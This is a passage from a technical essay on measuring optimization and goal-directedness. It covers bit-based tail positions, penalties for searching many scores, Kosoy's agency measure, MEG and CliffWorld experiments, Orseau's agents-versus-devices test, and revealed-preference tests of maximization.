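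The bound assumes the worst case, in which no action does well on two scores at once. If 500 scores are statistically independent, 39% of random actions reach 10 bits on at least one, compared with 0.1% if all 500 are copies of the same score. An observer who has all the drafts can replace the bound with an exact count by finding each draft's best rank on any of the scores. Suppose the submitted answer ranks first on one of the 500 scores, and 60 of the 1,000 drafts, including the answer, rank first on at least one. The answer then keeps 4.1 bits.

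The number m is easy to undercount. An observer who succeeds on the third guess, but would have kept going to the 500th, has in effect searched all 500. One way to be fair to early guesses is to set the penalties in advance, with log₂ k(k + 1) bits for the kth score on the list. The penalty is then 3.6 bits for the third score and 17.9 bits for the 500th. This works for a list of any length, even an infinite one, because the shares 1/k(k + 1) never add up to more than 1.

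### Charging a score for its description

Often the observer has no list of candidate scores, and instead looks at the action and thinks of a score on which it happens to be extreme. The remedy is to penalize every score that anyone could write down according to the length of its description.

Fix a language in which no complete description is the beginning of another, and let K(u) be the length in bits of the shortest description of u. Someone who wrote descriptions by flipping a coin for each bit would produce that one with probability 2^−K(u). Since no two descriptions can come from the same flips, these probabilities sum to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. Requiring K(u) extra bits of each score therefore gives

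P_ref( at least K(u) + b bits on some u ) ≤ Σ 2^−(K(u) + b) ≤ 2^−b

Only the bits beyond K(u) count, and they count in full even if the observer invented the score after seeing the action. A list of 500 scores is the special case in which every score's description has the same length, about 9 bits.

Subtracting the length of a score's description from the bits of extremity it gives an action rules out most scores tailored to a single action. A score that singles out one random-looking string of 30 coin flips gives that string 30 bits, but the score's description must include the string, which takes about 30 bits, so almost nothing is left. Thirty heads in a row still counts as extreme after the subtraction, because "all heads" is a short description.

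The observer must also fix the description language beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann note that description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and for any given object, some language encodes it as a single 0. An observer who chose the language last could therefore give a contrived score a very short description. A smaller difficulty is that no program can find the shortest description in general. The observer can safely use the length of any description they have written instead, since it is never shorter than the shortest one.

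The penalty for a score's description length can be far too large. A 40-character line of code takes 320 bits at eight bits per character, while one choice among 1,000 drafts provides at most 9.97 bits of evidence. Unless the language has short names for likely objectives, a single action can't provide enough evidence to outweigh the penalty for describing the objective that explains it.

Many actions together can justify a score that takes many bits to specify, because those bits are counted against them only once. But the joint result has fewer bits than the sum of the actions' bits. Suppose an assistant makes 20 independent decisions, and each choice has 3 bits. The total is 60, but 20 random choices average a total of 29 and reach 60 about once in 14,000 tries, so the joint result has about 14 bits. In the long run each such decision adds about half a bit, so it would take more than 600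 of them to offset the 320-bit line of code.

#### Yudkowsky's accounts

Yudkowsky's own answer to the coin problem was a test of message length. Saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. If it doesn't, we gain nothing by supposing that the mind exists. In his accounting, the observer uses up some evidence in supposing that an optimizer exists, some in inferring what it wants and some in inferring its power. The resulting theory then has to explain more than the evidence used in these steps.

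The tail position fits into these accounts exactly. Describing an action x with an efficient code based on the reference distribution takes −log₂ P_ref(x) bits. Alternatively, one can describe the score u, state that x has b bits on it, and then pick out x among the actions that do at least as well. The last step is b bits cheaper than before, because the search covers only a share 2^−b of the distribution. The saving is

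b − K(u) − (cost of stating b)

For 30 heads in a row, if "all heads" takes 6 bits and a standard code for the number 30 takes 9, the message is 15 bits shorter than a list of the flips. The bits used to state b, which is 30 here, are what Yudkowsky meant by the evidence used to infer an optimizer's power. The bound from Kraft's inequality leaves them out.

Even so, a shorter message isn't enough to establish a mind. Yudkowsky added that there must also be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, we lose nothing by saying "it always comes up heads" instead of "it wants to come up heads". He thinks talk of goals is worthwhile when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the intermediate steps, perhaps because we keep disturbing them.

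### Kosoy's measure

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has built the same trade-off into a definition of agency. An earlier, simpler measure, from Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, takes an agent's loss function as given. It defines the agent's intelligence as the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a baseline distribution does at least as well as the agent. This is the tail position in bits, applied to whole policies instead of single actions.

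In Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), nobody supplies the objective. One of the measures defined there searches all computable utility functions U and charges for them:

g′(π) = sup over U, M of [ −log₂ Pr( random policy does at least as well as π on U ) − K(U, M) ]

M stands for the assumptions about the environment that the expected utilities depend on. The random policy is drawn from a distribution that favors policies with short programs. The bound from Kraft's inequality also applies here, so a policy drawn from that distribution scores above b with probability at most 2^−b, however many utility functions the search covers.

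A utility function that only rewards following π doesn't give π a high score. It takes about as long to describe as π, and the first term can't exceed the description length of π by more than a small constant, because the random policy is sometimes π itself. To score highly, a policy must do well on an objective much simpler than the policy. Kosoy slightly prefers a variant that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well.

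A reader pointed out in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a program that tries every plan and keeps the best one may optimize powerfully and still score low. Such a program can be very short, and programs that short aren't rare in the reference distribution. Kosoy agreed, and said she regards this version as a toy model because it ignores computing time. A more realistic version would also penalize the enormous time such a program needs. The flaw comes from the choice of reference distribution, not from the penalty for describing the objective, so it doesn't affect an auditor who ranks an answer among 1,000 drafts.

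### Infer on some decisions, test on others

Both corrections require the observer to calculate a penalty for the search. This is hopeless if the score is, for example, a neural network with millions of parameters fitted to the system's behavior. A cleaner method is to infer the score from some of the decisions, freeze it, and rank fresh decisions by it. The search didn't use the fresh decisions, however long it took, so only one score is tested on them and there is no penalty to subtract.

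An observer has 40 independent decisions and 500 candidate scores that are unrelated to one another. The observer picks the score with the highest average percentile on the first 20 decisions and applies it to the other 20. Ties count as half a win.

| What the observer is studying | Average percentile, first 20 | Average percentile, next 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A system that chooses at random | 69 | 50 |
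| A maximizer whose true score has a correlation of 0.5 with one candidate | 88 | 88 |
| Any system, on a score that gives 1 to its first 20 actions and 0 to all others | 100 | 50 |

The random system looks mildly purposeful until it is tested on new decisions. The second row uses the jointly normal scores from before, with the maximizer at the 99.9th percentile of its true score. In the last row, the made-to-measure score gives every action in a new decision a 0, so all the actions tie.

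An average of 88 over 20 fresh decisions is strong evidence against chance. Random choices would do that well about once in 60 billion tries, which is 36 bits of evidence. But splitting the data leaves fewer decisions to test. If the observer wrote down the 500 scores beforehand, it is better to use all 40 decisions and subtract 9 bits to correct for the search. An average of 88 over 40 decisions is worth 69 bits, so 60 remain after the correction. Splitting is useful when nobody knows how many scores were considered.

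As with any held-out evaluator, reusing the fresh decisions weakens the evidence they provide. Trying k inferred scores on them reduces that evidence by log₂ k bits. The two sets of decisions must also be independent. If the second twenty prompts were light rewordings of the first twenty, a memorized answer could pass as a recovered objective.

Testing a score on fresh decisions also answers an objection about circularity. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. The commenter thought it would be circular to derive a utility function from these frequencies and then measure the ball's optimization against it. Using new rolls for the measurement removes the circularity. If the three holes are equally likely in the reference distribution,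 the ball averages 1.17 bits on later rolls, against 0.72 for a random choice of hole. The ball passes the test, yet few people would say that it wants to be in the large hole. Success on fresh decisions shows that the score captures a regularity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) applies the same standard to a whole class of utility functions at once, by measuring how well they predict behavior.

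### What behavior leaves undetermined

Even perfect behavior is compatible with many scores. Some differ only in their unit and zero point, which don't affect ranks. Others differ in how they rank the options the agent rejected. When an agent always takes its best option, each choice shows only that this option scored at least as high as the rest, which could be in any order.

Kosoy ran into this when she conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two utility functions, the functions are nearly the same, up to scale and zero point, in the neighborhood of each possible history. A commenter suggested a counterexample from the game Go, where the winning strategy wouldn't change if some strange position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed and gave a simpler case, in which the two utility functions differ only after an action the policy never takes. She withdrew the conjecture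 as stated, though other versions may hold.

A perfect maximizer's own choices come first on every score that explains them, so their tail position hardly depends on which score the observer recovers. The number of bits can still vary if the score allows ties at the top. Another system's actions may be among the options the maximizer rejected, and two recovered scores can place those options completely differently. An auditor who infers an objective from one model and uses it to grade a second could therefore get very different grades depending on which objective was inferred.

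Sequences of actions add another ambiguity. Suppose a reward is changed so that it gives an agent 5 extra points for opening a file and takes them back when the agent closes it. If every complete run ends with the file closed, these changes cancel, and each run keeps its total and its rank. But the single step of opening the file may move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Behavior that reflects only totals is consistent with both rewards, so an observer who infers a reward from it should use that reward to rank whole runs, not single steps.

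A noisy agent can reveal more about its values than a perfect one. A common method in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that agents choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, an agent that picks option A four times as often as option B values A by ln 4, or about 1.39, units more than B, and with enough repetitions we can rank even the options it rarely chooses. The method depends on errors following this pattern, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people also err in systematic ways, and repeated systematic errors distort the inference.

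### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this worry as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help identify the reward, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

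One would expect simplicity to rescue the inference, as it does in science. But three absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for following the policy
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for following the policy

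Each of these pairs of a planner and a reward takes only slightly longer to describe than the policy itself, and no pair can be much shorter than the policy, because describing a pair also describes the policy it produces. The true pair can also be changed by reversing the reward and using a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The reversed pair produces the same policy and has nearly the same length. Someone who uses description length to infer what a person wants could therefore end up working for the opposite.

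Even if the true pair is itself the shortest way to generate the policy, at best it ties with the others, up to a small constant, so simplicity still doesn't give a unique answer. The true pair may be the shortest way because people do have goals and do plan, and a program that left this out might have to be much longer. This is some reason to doubt Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim that a reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones.

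Kosoy's measure rejects all three absurd pairs. On a reward of zero, every policy does as well as the observed one. The reward for following the policy takes so long to describe that the penalty for length cancels its gain. On the negative of that reward, the observed policy does worst. The measure rejects these pairs because it counts only success, which means assuming from the start that the agent is trying to score high rather than low. Any use of the tail position requires the same assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, one that observation can't supply, and conclude that inference has to include some such assumptions.

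A harder case is an agent that tries to do well but makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a coding assistant writes good programs but always forgets to handle empty input. Its answers rank high on "correct code" and a little higher on "correct code, except on empty input". If the exception takes 20 bits to describe and each decision adds a fifth of a bit in favor of the second score, that score is ahead after 100 decisions. It will also fit new decisions better. Even with a penalty on description length, a consistent mistake can therefore end up in the inferred goal, and more data makes this more likely.

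The longer score better predicts what the assistant will write next, but it is the wrong score for an engineer who wants to improve the assistant, or for anyone who asks what it would do if it noticed the error. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes part of this, expecting reliable inference of a utility function only in the limit of very high agency, where few mistakes remain. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest starting from people's frequent agreement about when someone else is being irrational. Behavior alone can't produce this agreement, so people must share some assumptions, which an inference method could use.

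### A tail area is not a likelihood ratio

The commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* who compared 10 bits with an expected 100 objected to the whole form of the argument. To judge whether an optimizer was at work, we should compare how probable the observed result is with an optimizer and without one, ignoring better results that didn't happen.

If the selection program in the coding example always submitted the smallest edit, its answer would have ranked first for smallness. It ranked 20th, which refutes that hypothesis despite the 5.6 bits. A satisficer that picks at random from the 50 smallest edits would submit the 20th with probability 1/50, compared with 1/1,000 for a program that picks at random from all the drafts, so the same result favors the satisficer by 20 to 1.

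The commenter conceded that the argument might work if an optimizer were as likely to reach any one number of bits as any other. This can be checked. Without optimization, and with no ties, the density at b bits is 2^−b · ln 2. If an optimizer's result is spread evenly from 0 to B bits, its density is 1/B, and the ratio of the two is

likelihood ratio = 2^b / (B · ln 2)

With B = 100, a 10-bit result favors an optimizer by about 15 to 1, far less than the 1,024 to 1 that the tail position seems to imply. Any result below 6.1 bits is evidence against an optimizer. This 6.1-bit threshold comes from not knowing how powerful the optimizer is, and it corresponds to the bits needed to state b in Yudkowsky's accounts.

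The objection doesn't affect the corrections for searching. They limit how often random actions will look impressive, and that limit doesn't depend on what an optimizer would have done.

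## Can goal pursuit be measured over a whole class of possible objectives?

An action's tail position depends on a single scoring function, so an observer who suspects that a system has a goal, but doesn't know which, has to try the candidates one by one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three colleagues, proposes a measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), that can cover a whole class of candidates. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function with some degree of competence.

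### The mouse and the cheese

A mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility function gives 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't yet predict anything definite, because the mouse might be good or bad at getting it. MEG therefore allows for every level of competence. For each expected utility the mouse could achieve, it takes the policy with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything more about the mouse. For a single decision, such a policy chooses option d with probability

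π_β(d) ∝ exp( β · U(d) )

The number β stands for competence. At zero the mouse moves at random, at high values it nearly always takes the best option, and at negative values it tends to avoid the cheese. MEG uses whichever β predicts the actual policy π best, and compares its predictions with a uniform guess among the n options:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(d) − log(1/n) ]

The logarithms are natural, and over a series of decisions the gains add up.

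Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, which gives the move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a uniform guess, the average is −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the prediction is perfect and MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

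The table lists these figures in bits beside the tail position of each move, averaged over many trials. A move toward the cheese has a tail position of one half, or 1 bit, and a move away has 0 bits.

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Average bits from tail position | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Never | 0 | 1 |

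The tail position measures how well the mouse does compared with its alternatives, and even a random mouse gets half a bit. MEG instead measures how well the utility function predicts the mouse's choices. A mouse that never reaches the cheese is as predictable as one that always does, because a negative β fits its choices perfectly.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends this symmetry by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and perfect avoidance isn't accidental either. Anyone who dislikes the symmetry can make MEG negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. Unlike Kosoy's measure and the tail position, unsigned MEG doesn't rely on the assumption that a system is trying to score high, so it can't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

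### What the sizes of the utilities contribute

Doubling every utility, or adding a constant to each, leaves MEG unchanged. If the utilities double, the best β halves, and the predictions stay the same. Fixing β at 1, as a simpler method would, makes the result depend on the scale of the utilities. For the mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, even though its behavior is the same.

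But MEG, unlike a tail position, depends on more than the order of the actions. The log probability under π_β is β times the utility minus a term that the policy can't affect, so its average depends on the policy only through expected utility. MEG is therefore the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from random choice among policies with the same expected utility. Garrabrant's proposal for measuring optimization applied the same construction to outcomes, with a minus sign for losses.

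For example, a system that always picks the second best of 1,000 options has a tail position of 9.0 bits, whatever the utilities are.

| Utilities of the 1,000 options | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| Best 1, second best 0.999, all others 0 | 9.0 |
| Equally spaced | 8.0 |
| Best 1, second best 0.001, all others 0 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the system's utility is no higher than a random choice would get on average, so assuming that it pursues this utility function doesn't help predict its choices. Unlike ranks, this measure accounts for how much better one option is than another, but the observer has to supply utilities and not just an ordering. The two measures agree for a perfect maximizer. If k of n options tie for best and the system always picks one of them, both equal log(n/k).

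That MEG depends only on expected utility also makes it a measure of performance, which is a drawback if we want to know how hard a system tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures don't separate goal-directedness from ability. (Tom Everitt worked on both papers.) Their alternative is a ratio:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the system's abilities − random performance)

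Testing each ability separately gives an estimate of the denominator. For example, a language model may have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Its accuracy when it only has to measure one block shows how well it could choose. Most of the models tested in early 2025 did worse on some tasks than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. The ratio is negative for a system that does worse than chance. Calculating the ratio requires a named objective, so it can't replace MEG when the objective is unknown.

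### Searching a class of utility functions

For an unknown objective, MEG is the highest value that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The class may contain every function of certain *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Changing a utility function's unit or zero point doesn't affect MEG, so only three functions of that variable need comparing: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. For the 80% mouse, the first two each give 0.19 and indifference gives 0. The maximum is therefore 0.19, the same value an observer who knew the mouse wanted cheese would get.

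Larger classes need a search. For a system that moves through a series of states, the researchers represent the utility function by a neural network and adjust it along with β:

1. Start with random network weights and some value of β.
2. Working backward from the last decision, calculate the value of each action in each state, assuming that later choices also follow the random-but-competent pattern for this β.
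3. Turn these values into predicted probabilities for every action.
4. Compare the expected utility of the actual policy with that of the predicted one. If the actual policy does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower β.
5. Adjust the network to raise the utility of states that the actual policy visits more than predicted, and to lower the utility of states it visits less.
6. Repeat until the predictions stop improving, then report how far they beat a uniform guess.

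To do the calculation, an observer needs a record of what the system did and a way to run other policies in the same environment to find out what utility they would achieve.

The result is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because the search finds a function in the class but not necessarily the best one. When the utility function is known, prediction quality has a single peak as β varies, so gradual adjustment approaches it. With a neural network there may be many peaks, and the search can stop at a lower one. A low result may therefore mean that no utility function in the class explains the behavior, or that the search missed the one that does.

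### Cliffs and wide goals

The researchers tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal gives 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The network assigned a utility to each square.

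One experiment widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured an optimal policy for each version. Each measurement is a total over a whole run, in natural logarithms.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

More policies do well on a wider goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuit. The true-reward figure falls by more than half, though it rises slightly from three squares to four. The unknown-objective figure hardly changes, because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behavior much better than the true reward does. With three squares, the gap of 16.8 means a typical run is about 20 million times as probable under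 the utility function the search found as under the true reward.

The search therefore found strong goal-directedness, but toward a narrower goal than the one the policy was built to achieve. The best-fitting utility function predicts the system's behavior better than its real objective does, but an observer who assumed the two were the same would be wrong here.

In the first row, the true reward's score of 37.8 is also a lower bound on what a perfect search would find, provided the network can represent that reward. The average search reached only 34.3.

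In the other experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and the optimal action otherwise. MEG fell toward zero as ε rose, but much faster for the true reward than for an unknown objective. At ε = 0.1, it was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for an unknown objective, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy. The drop to 2.4 is surprising for an agent that acts optimally nine times in ten. It probably occurs because mistakes in MEG's model are rarer when they lose more reward, while this agent errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The agent loses so much reward that the model can match its expected utility only with a policy that is close to random. When the objective is unknown, the search can avoid this by finding a utility function on which those mistakes lose less utility.

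### Someone still has to choose the variables

MEG doesn't require a named utility function, but someone must still specify what the function may depend on, and that choice can completely change the answer.

A mouse that always goes left reaches the cheese half the time, so its MEG with respect to the cheese is 0. Its MEG with respect to its final position is 0.69, the maximum. A cheese-seeking mouse has an MEG of 0.69 for the cheese but 0 for its final position, since it ends up on each side equally often. An observer who recorded only positions would conclude that the cheese-seeking mouse has no goal. To detect its goal from positions, the observer would need a utility function that also depends on where the cheese was. Similarly, the outputs of an assistant that follows instructions may look aimless unless the target variables include the instruction.

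If the target variables are the system's own actions, a utility function can reward exactly what a policy does, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG. Someone could flip a coin for each of 20 two-way decisions, write down the results, and have a machine follow the list. The machine's MEG with respect to its own actions would be 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. For the same reason, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. The paper guards against objectives tailored to a policy by leaving the actions out of the target variables. Taking the maximum over a class of objectives carries no penalty for the size of the class, whereas corrections for searching many scores do include one.

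An observer can check how serious this problem is by computing MEG for randomly drawn deterministic policies, using the same target variables. If their MEG is nearly as high as that of the system under study, the system's high value shows only that the class of objectives can fit almost any policy. This check treats MEG itself as a score and finds where the system falls in its tail.

A theorem in the paper makes the choice a little easier. If the system's decisions affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, then MEG for all utility functions of the intermediate variables is at least as high as MEG for all utility functions of the target. So if a system is steering toward a result next week, and its actions affect that result only through what happens tomorrow, evidence of the steering is already present in tomorrow's state.

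The result also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different regions and behave very differently there, so their MEG can differ by any amount. Intervening to change the situation would help separate a lasting goal from one that only happens to fit. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) includes a minimal requirement of this kind in its definition of an agent. Since a constant utility function would make anything an agent, an agent counts as *non-trivial* only if its behavior differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system.

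### Goals against mechanisms

MEG compares a utility function only with chance, so it can be positive for regularities that don't come from goals. For example, a ball that ends up most often in the largest of three holes has a MEG of 0.27 with respect to the hole it ends up in. A few facts about slopes and holes would explain this without any goal.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a mechanical and a goal-based description of the same system. The system is treated either as a *device* that follows a rule mapping inputs to outputs, or as an *agent* that pursues a goal and takes the best action except for occasional errors. They spread the probability of each description over many possible rules or goals, then use Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

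Some of their examples, taken from Dennett, show how to compare describing a system as a device with describing it as pursuing a goal. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. Describing the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" takes only a few words.

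Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device description lets the triangle react to the square in front of it and its own last move. The agent description gives it one of the balloons as a goal. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the observed moves' probability under each description, so a lower number means a better fit.

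| Behavior | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The third row shows that an agent needn't be efficient. The balloon was so hard to reach that arriving at all was good evidence of agency. In the last row, guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would give 138.6, which is better than either description. The method classifies the random triangle as a device only because the method has no third option, whereas the triangle's MEG would be close to zero.

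Spreading probability over goals also penalizes the search for the right one. If the possible goals are four equally likely balloons, the right balloon starts with a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.4. For larger classes, the researchers suggest giving simpler goals more weight, which works like a penalty on description length.

The result still depends on the observer's choices. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. Its moves scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a single goal, where lower is a better fit, so it looked like a device. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals on the way, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent. The weights on goals and devices matter too. If devices are penalized for computing time but agents aren't penalized for planning, almost anything looks like an agent, so Orseau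 and colleagues suggest penalizing goals more heavily. They accept that the result depends on such choices and call it a subjective probability.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of its cases are variations on the mouse example.

In one, there is no cheese. All routes are then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching, and MEG with respect to getting cheese is 0 for every behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible value, so all behaviors are equally directed toward the cheese. But a value of 0 means that the mouse's moves provide no evidence about whether it wants cheese, which is correct. Getting such evidence requires putting cheese in the maze. The objection would be a serious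 problem for a ratio such as that of Everitt and colleagues, which becomes zero divided by zero when nothing the system does can matter, but MEG is not a ratio.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the target variable is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, MEG is 0. If the target includes the route, a mouse that always goes left can have a MEG of 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the answer depends on how we choose to describe the situation. It does, but the first figure concerns only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, while the second also concerns how it gets there.

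Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same MEG. A maze with two kinds of cheese might separate some of them, and one with other food might separate more, but an observer can always think of a finer distinction that no experiment has tested. The problem also arises in practice. In CliffWorld, a narrower goal fitted better than the actual reward, even though the designers knew that reward exactly.

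MEG also treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best action depends on what the other will do. An observer can hold one mouse's policy fixed and measure the other against it, but the measurement may no longer apply once the first mouse adapts. Methods from game theory handle both mice at once, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

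Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioral tests with tests of the model's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining internal states would resolve these problems, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie in the environment. For example, a mouse that seeks only something yellow may still be directed toward cheese.

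The dispute is fairly narrow. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measurement reveals how well a system fits the framework used to model it, not a property of the system alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes nearly the same view of its own measure, MEG, interpreting it as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. If two observers agree on the decisions, target variables, class of utility functions and environment, MEG has the same value for both, even if their searches find different lower bounds.

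MEG can't make observers agree on which variables to use. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency requires a *reference frame*, which includes a boundary around the system, a choice of causal variables and a rule for what counts as a meaningful goal. Without such a rule, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees would count as having that goal. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict and explain, which would make some frames better than others for a given purpose. This would also encourage observers to try many sets of variables and report the one with the highest MEG, so the variables, like a guessed score, need testing on decisions that weren't used to choose them.

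## Can consistent choices reveal maximization without a named objective?

MEG still requires someone to choose its target variables, but economists since Paul Samuelson in 1938 have looked for maximization in choices alone. They call a person's choices *rationalizable* if a single ranking of the options would explain all of them. This test requires no theory of what the person wants, so it seems to offer a way to recognize a maximizer before knowing its objective.

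### Can anyone refute "everyone maximizes something"?

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981, and again in *The Principles of Economics* (1992), that criticizing the assumption of maximization is futile. Properly stated, he wrote, the assumption is that every decision-maker maximizes something. Nobody can verify this, because there are always more decision-makers to check. Nobody can refute it either, because a critic who points to someone who maximizes nothing must first rule out everything that person might be maximizing. Boland thought the assumption was meaningful and could well be false, but that nobody could ever show that it is.

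Bruce Caldwell replied in 1983 that the main problem is the unnamed objective, because we learn nothing from hearing that people maximize "glitch" if nobody knows what glitch is. He added that a defender of maximization can always explain away inconsistent choices by saying the person's tastes or information changed.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin challenges the logic itself in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986). He points out that a claim that something exists can be refuted if everything that might fit the claim would have the same visible consequence. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers a to b, finds b at least as good as c, and finds c at least as good as a. A utility function V that fits these choices would need V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a), which is impossible, so the choices rule out every candidate for V without the need to list them.

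Mongin borrows a simpler example from Herbert Simon. If y is 2 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 2, the data refute the claim that y = kx for some constant k. If k may differ between observations, the same data no longer refute the claim. Similarly, we can always find a score that fits any single choice, so a claim of maximization can be tested only if one ranking must cover many choices.

Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, reject both Boland's argument and Mongin's reply. But a cycle of choices contradicts every fixed ranking, and Boland partly conceded the point. In a note to the 1992 version, he cites Mongin and allows that the claim may become refutable once someone completes it, for example by requiring transitive preferences.

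Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, complete the hypothesis without naming any objective. Their decision-maker picks exactly one option from each of various sets, and is a maximizer if some complete and transitive ranking of all the options has the picked option at the top of each set. Caldwell's first objection no longer applies, because the ranking may come from profit, pleasure or a glitch. His second doesn't apply either, because a change of taste that produces inconsistent choices counts as a failure to maximize.

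### A contradiction in two purchases

Suppose a coffee costs $2 and a roll $1, and someone spends $10 on 4 coffees and 2 rolls. Later a coffee costs $1 and a roll $2, and the same person spends $10 on 2 coffees and 4 rolls. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8.

The first time, the person could have bought the second basket and had $2 left for more coffee or rolls. If more is always better, the first basket must be strictly better than the second. But by the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that the second basket is strictly better than the first, so no stable ranking fits both purchases, whether the person prefers coffee or rolls.

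The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends this to longer chains. Buying a basket shows that the buyer considers it at least as good as any other that cost no more at the time, and strictly better than any that cost less. GARP rules out any chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting basket and includes at least one strict comparison.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that these cycles are the only obstacle. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the theorem, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains them. To check this, a computer looks for a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that

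uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ · pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t

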